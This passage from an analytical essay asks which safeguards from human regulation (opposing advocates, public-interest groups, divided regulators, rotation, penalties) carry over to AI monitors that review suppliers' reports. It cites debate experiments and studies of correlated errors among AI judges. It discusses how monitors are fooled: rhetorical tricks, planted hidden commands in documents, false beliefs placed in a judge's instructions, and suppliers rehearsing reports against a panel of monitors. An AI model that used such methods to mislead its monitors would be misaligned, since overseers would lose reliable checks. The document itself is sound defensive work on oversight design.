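The agency could instead hire one advocate for a tighter limit and another for a looser one, and pay each only for winning. Each advocate wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. A prize of about $4,170 covers her costs. The agency would pay the two advocates a combined $2,000 on average, a third of what the single investigator would cost. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and finds that partisan agents are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

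Most of this saving disappears with AI monitors, because the manufacturer can tell a model to look for evidence on both sides without paying it $12,500. A similar problem could arise in training if a developer rewarded only final verdicts, since a model might learn to stop searching once it could justify one. This is a conjecture that developers could test.

Milgrom and Roberts's argument for having advocates applies more directly. They argue that opposing parties can help an unsophisticated decision maker, and an AI monitor that judges only the information it is given is unsophisticated in this sense.

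### Giving public-interest groups a seat at the table

Regulators and companies that deal with each other often can learn to cooperate, which may solve problems faster than prosecution. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, point out that the same familiarity also makes capture and corruption easier. Their solution is "tripartism", which brings a public-interest group into the relationship between the regulator and the company. The group gets three powers:

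1. It can see all the information the regulator has.
2. It takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

In a factory, for instance, an elected union safety representative would accompany the government inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report. If the inspector wrongly failed to act, the representative could go to court. Laffont and Tirole describe a weaker version, in which a public hearing lets watchdog groups try to change a rule proposed by a regulator who may side with industry.

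Companies can capture public-interest groups too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting groups compete for the role, so that members or rivals can replace a representative who becomes too friendly with the company. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they don't take the subtler influence of interest groups seriously enough.

The evidence for tripartism is thin. An article version of the argument, *Tripartism* (1991), calls the case for it "purely theoretical". Public-interest groups commented on only 48% of the American air-toxics rules, so a right to take part doesn't guarantee participation. Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated this problem. They wrote that tripartism will not work where the weaker party lacks power and information, and suggested that the state could pay for technical consultants.

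An AI version of tripartism might give an opposing group, or a second AI system working for that group, everything the monitor receives. The group could answer the supplier's claims before the monitor reaches a verdict and send doubtful cases to a person. AI could make it much easier for a group with two scientists to go through a long technical file, but the supplier could also use AI to make the file longer.

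### What experiments on AI debate found

AI debate is the closest experimental test of this idea. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a less capable model decides which is right. Researchers proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

Debate has helped human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. People chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before they read a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy started low because, by design, about half the judges held a false belief about the topic. In a separate group that heard from only one advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This suggests that the gain came from hearing opposing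 arguments, and not just from extra information.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues then put a true or a false belief about the topic in the judge's instructions. After the debate, Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered a little better from a false belief, improving from 4% to 20%. Debate may therefore do little to correct a monitor if the monitored party helped write its instructions.

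Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and then, in a separate role, criticised it, while the weaker model judged. Adding the critic to the proposer's defence raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

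Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. This pattern is plausible but tentative, since there were only five pairs. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, so a principal may not need several rounds of argument.

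A debate can also reward rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates between AI models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, a logical fallacy or a longer argument. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which of the four tricks worked.

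Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average trick might have less effect than their results suggest. But a supplier could screen its arguments the same way before submitting them.

Training with an opponent may make a judge harder to fool. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their maths experiment, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut some useful detail. Wagner criticised the lack of a similar limit on what companies send to agencies.

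In the programming and logic problems, the judge and critic could see everything they needed to test an answer, but the valve monitor can't. A critic that has only the supplier's report might notice a missing test or two figures that don't match, but it can't discover that the valves failed at 25 bar. To catch a consistent lie, the critic needs its own source, such as a laboratory's records or complaints from other customers.

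### Dividing the work between regulators

A principal can also appoint several monitors. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting regulatory tasks between self-interested regulators can protect against capture, because each regulator has less room to make deals.

As a simplified example, suppose an inspector can hide a factory's violation, and her silence is worth $100,000 to a profitable factory and $40,000 to a struggling one. If she can also see the factory's accounts, she knows how much to ask for, and the environmental agency has to offer her more than $100,000 to report a profitable factory. If another regulator keeps the accounts, she can ask for no more than $40,000 if she wants to be sure the factory will accept. The agency can then outbid the factory by offering her slightly more than $40,000.

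The argument depends on the inspector making an offer that any factory would accept. If she is willing to risk a refusal, she may still ask for $100,000. The paper's result also depends on regulators making offers that no one would refuse.

The argument that dividing work prevents bribery applies mainly to the people who build and run AI monitors, because the monitors themselves don't negotiate bribes. Dividing the work among monitors can still help. If one reads the supplier's report, a second reads the laboratory's records and a third reads customer complaints, the supplier can't mislead all of them with one document.

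### Three AI monitors with the same blind spots

It is much easier to give the same report to three models and count their votes. Suppose each model approves 10% of bad reports. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a bad report only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always make the same mistakes, all three approve it 10% of the time, and the second and third models add nothing.

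Actual models fall between these extremes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation between AI judges' mistakes on the same questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical mistakes. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, even though they came from three different companies.

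Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such shared failure would be expected if their errors were independent.

Both studies convert a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

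n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Kohli's nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and Hossain and colleagues' three leading models about 1.4. With Kohli's correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than 2.6.

We can use these correlations to estimate how often the monitors would approve a bad valve report. Suppose the three monitors all make the same decision in a share ρ of cases, and their errors are independent in the rest. All three then approve a bad report with probability 0.1ρ + 0.001(1 − ρ). The last column shows how often at least two approve it, which is enough for a majority.

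| Error correlation | All three approve a bad report | At least two approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.21 (Hossain and colleagues, open models) | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 0.39 (Kohli) | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| 0.56 (Hossain and colleagues, leading models) | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 10% | 10% |

These are rough estimates. The correlations come from other tasks, and a correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often three models fail together. At a correlation of 0.56, the chance of all three approving could be from about 2% to 6%. But even 2% is 20 times what a manufacturer would expect if it assumed the errors were independent.

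Tests of actual votes also show little gain. On one set of questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, while the individual models averaged 92%. But on a set of safety questions, the vote was right 68% of the time and the average model 71%. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, the best three-judge jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, and debate among the models never did better than the strongest model alone.

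A majority vote among models often rejects a correct answer that at least one of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The more sophisticated vote-counting methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

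Picking better models, or models from different companies, doesn't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Hossain and colleagues found little correlation (0.07) between leading models and small open ones, but adding the small models to a panel of leading ones also added weaker votes. Compared with the three best models alone, the mixed panel was right more often on the safety questions (71% against 68%) but less often on the other set (91.5% against 93.3%).

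Discussion can make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true belief and others a false one, then had them deliberate in threes. When all three ran on the same model, a judge that alone held the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, these rates were 19% and 26%. Requiring a consensus lowered the accuracy of same-model panels from 49% to 44%. Monitors should therefore give their verdicts separately, before they see each other's reasons.

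A manufacturer could also have a person review any report that at least one monitor rejects. Bad reports would then get through only if all three monitors approved them. The drawback is more false alarms. If each monitor independently rejected 10% of good reports, about 27% of good reports would need human review (1 − 0.9³).

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, not responses to an attack. Some attacks exploit a weakness that few models share. For example, only four of the 26 models that Zscaler tested paid for the fake licence key, so a second model would often have disagreed with the first. But a supplier that rehearses against all three monitors could produce a report that they all wrongly approve. The manufacturer should test its panel with planted commands and false claims, and count how often the monitors fail together.

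### Rotation

Agencies often rotate inspectors to keep them from becoming too close to the companies they regulate. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that rotation also prevents useful cooperation. They cite a study of 96 Australian regulators in which agencies were more likely to cooperate with a company when the same inspectors dealt with it regularly.

An AI monitor that starts each review with no memory of the last one doesn't form ties with the parties it monitors. Replacing it with another copy of the same model would change nothing, because any wording that fooled the old copy should fool the new one. Switching unpredictably between different models is more useful, since a supplier must then prepare for all of them. Shared weaknesses limit this benefit, because a report that fools one model may also fool the next.

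Rotation also puts new monitors at a disadvantage, because the company they monitor keeps its experience when monitors change, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. A manufacturer that switches AI models should keep its own history of each supplier's reports and give the relevant parts to the next monitor.

### Penalties for the people who send the documents

The courts in Brazil and Connecticut punished people for hidden commands without having to show that an AI system had obeyed them. Penalties like these carry over easily because they are meant to deter a human author, whatever kind of monitor reads the document. A manufacturer could write a similar penalty into its contracts, for example by refusing to pay an invoice if the supplier's report contains hidden instructions.

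Criminal law may be harder to use. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the main American law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits planted text poorly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted part of the law as depending on whether someone entered an area of a computer that was closed to them. A person who hides a command on their own web page hasn't entered anybody else's computer. The AI agent has permission to read the page, and it then acts with its user's permissions.

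Khanna compares planted commands with SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers unauthorised and illegal. American regulators have also held companies responsible for failing to prevent SQL injection. In 2003, the Federal Trade Commission settled with the clothing company Guess over inadequate protection against such attacks. Khanna proposes changing the computer-crime law to cover planted commands and requiring companies that deploy AI agents to take reasonable precautions.

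Penalties work only if the principal can find the text and identify who is responsible for it. That is easier for a court, which knows who filed a petition, than for somebody who finds a malicious web page. Punishment is also easier to justify for hidden commands and deliberate lies than for a flattering but accurate selection of evidence. To counter such selection, the principal needs disclosure rules and evidence from other sources.

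### Which safeguards transfer

| Safeguard | Version for an AI monitor | Condition | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice and funding | The principal picks the model, writes its instructions and pays for it | The software company has no stake in the verdict | Yes |
| Duty to disclose | Software counts missing items against the sender | The principal knows what should exist and can verify it | Yes |
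| Logged contacts | A record of files, instructions, model versions and verdicts | Somebody independent reads it | Yes |
| Penalties on senders | Fines, rejected documents or contract terms | The principal can find the text and the person responsible | Yes |
| Back-checks | People repeat a random sample of reviews using new measurements | The principal acts on the results, since the monitor won't fear them | With changes |
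| Opposing advocates | A critic answers the monitored party's claims | The critic has its own evidence and the monitor checks what it claims | With changes |
| Several monitors | Each reads different evidence and gives a separate verdict | The principal has tested how often they fail together | With changes |
| Rotation | Unannounced switches between different models | The models have different weaknesses and the principal keeps the records | With changes |
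| Rotation among copies of one model | None | None | No |
| Majority vote by similar models on one document | Several models read the same report | Their errors would have to be largely independent | Mostly no |
| Bonuses and career penalties for the monitor | None, except for the people who build or run it | None | No |
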